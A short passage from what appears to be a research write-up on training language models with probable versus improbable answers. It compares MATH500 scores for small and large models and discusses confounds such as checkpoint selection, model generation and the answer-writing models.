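After five epochs, the smallest model scored 57.6% on MATH500 with probable answers and 44.4% with improbable ones. The largest scored 92.0% and 93.0%, respectively. The evidence that probable answers help small models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that improbable answers help large ones. Each score is the best of up to 20 checkpoints, which favors lucky results on small benchmarks.

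Size may not be the whole explanation, because the models also come from different generations and the 7-billion-parameter one specializes in mathematics. One of the answer-writing models was also a Qwen model and the other was Google's Gemma, so the probable answers may have come mostly from Qwen. In that case, the comparison is partly between the two answer-writing models.

Influence scores may not reverse in the same way, but they also depend on the model and its stage of training. They are therefore safest to reuse when the same model is trained again on the same schedule.
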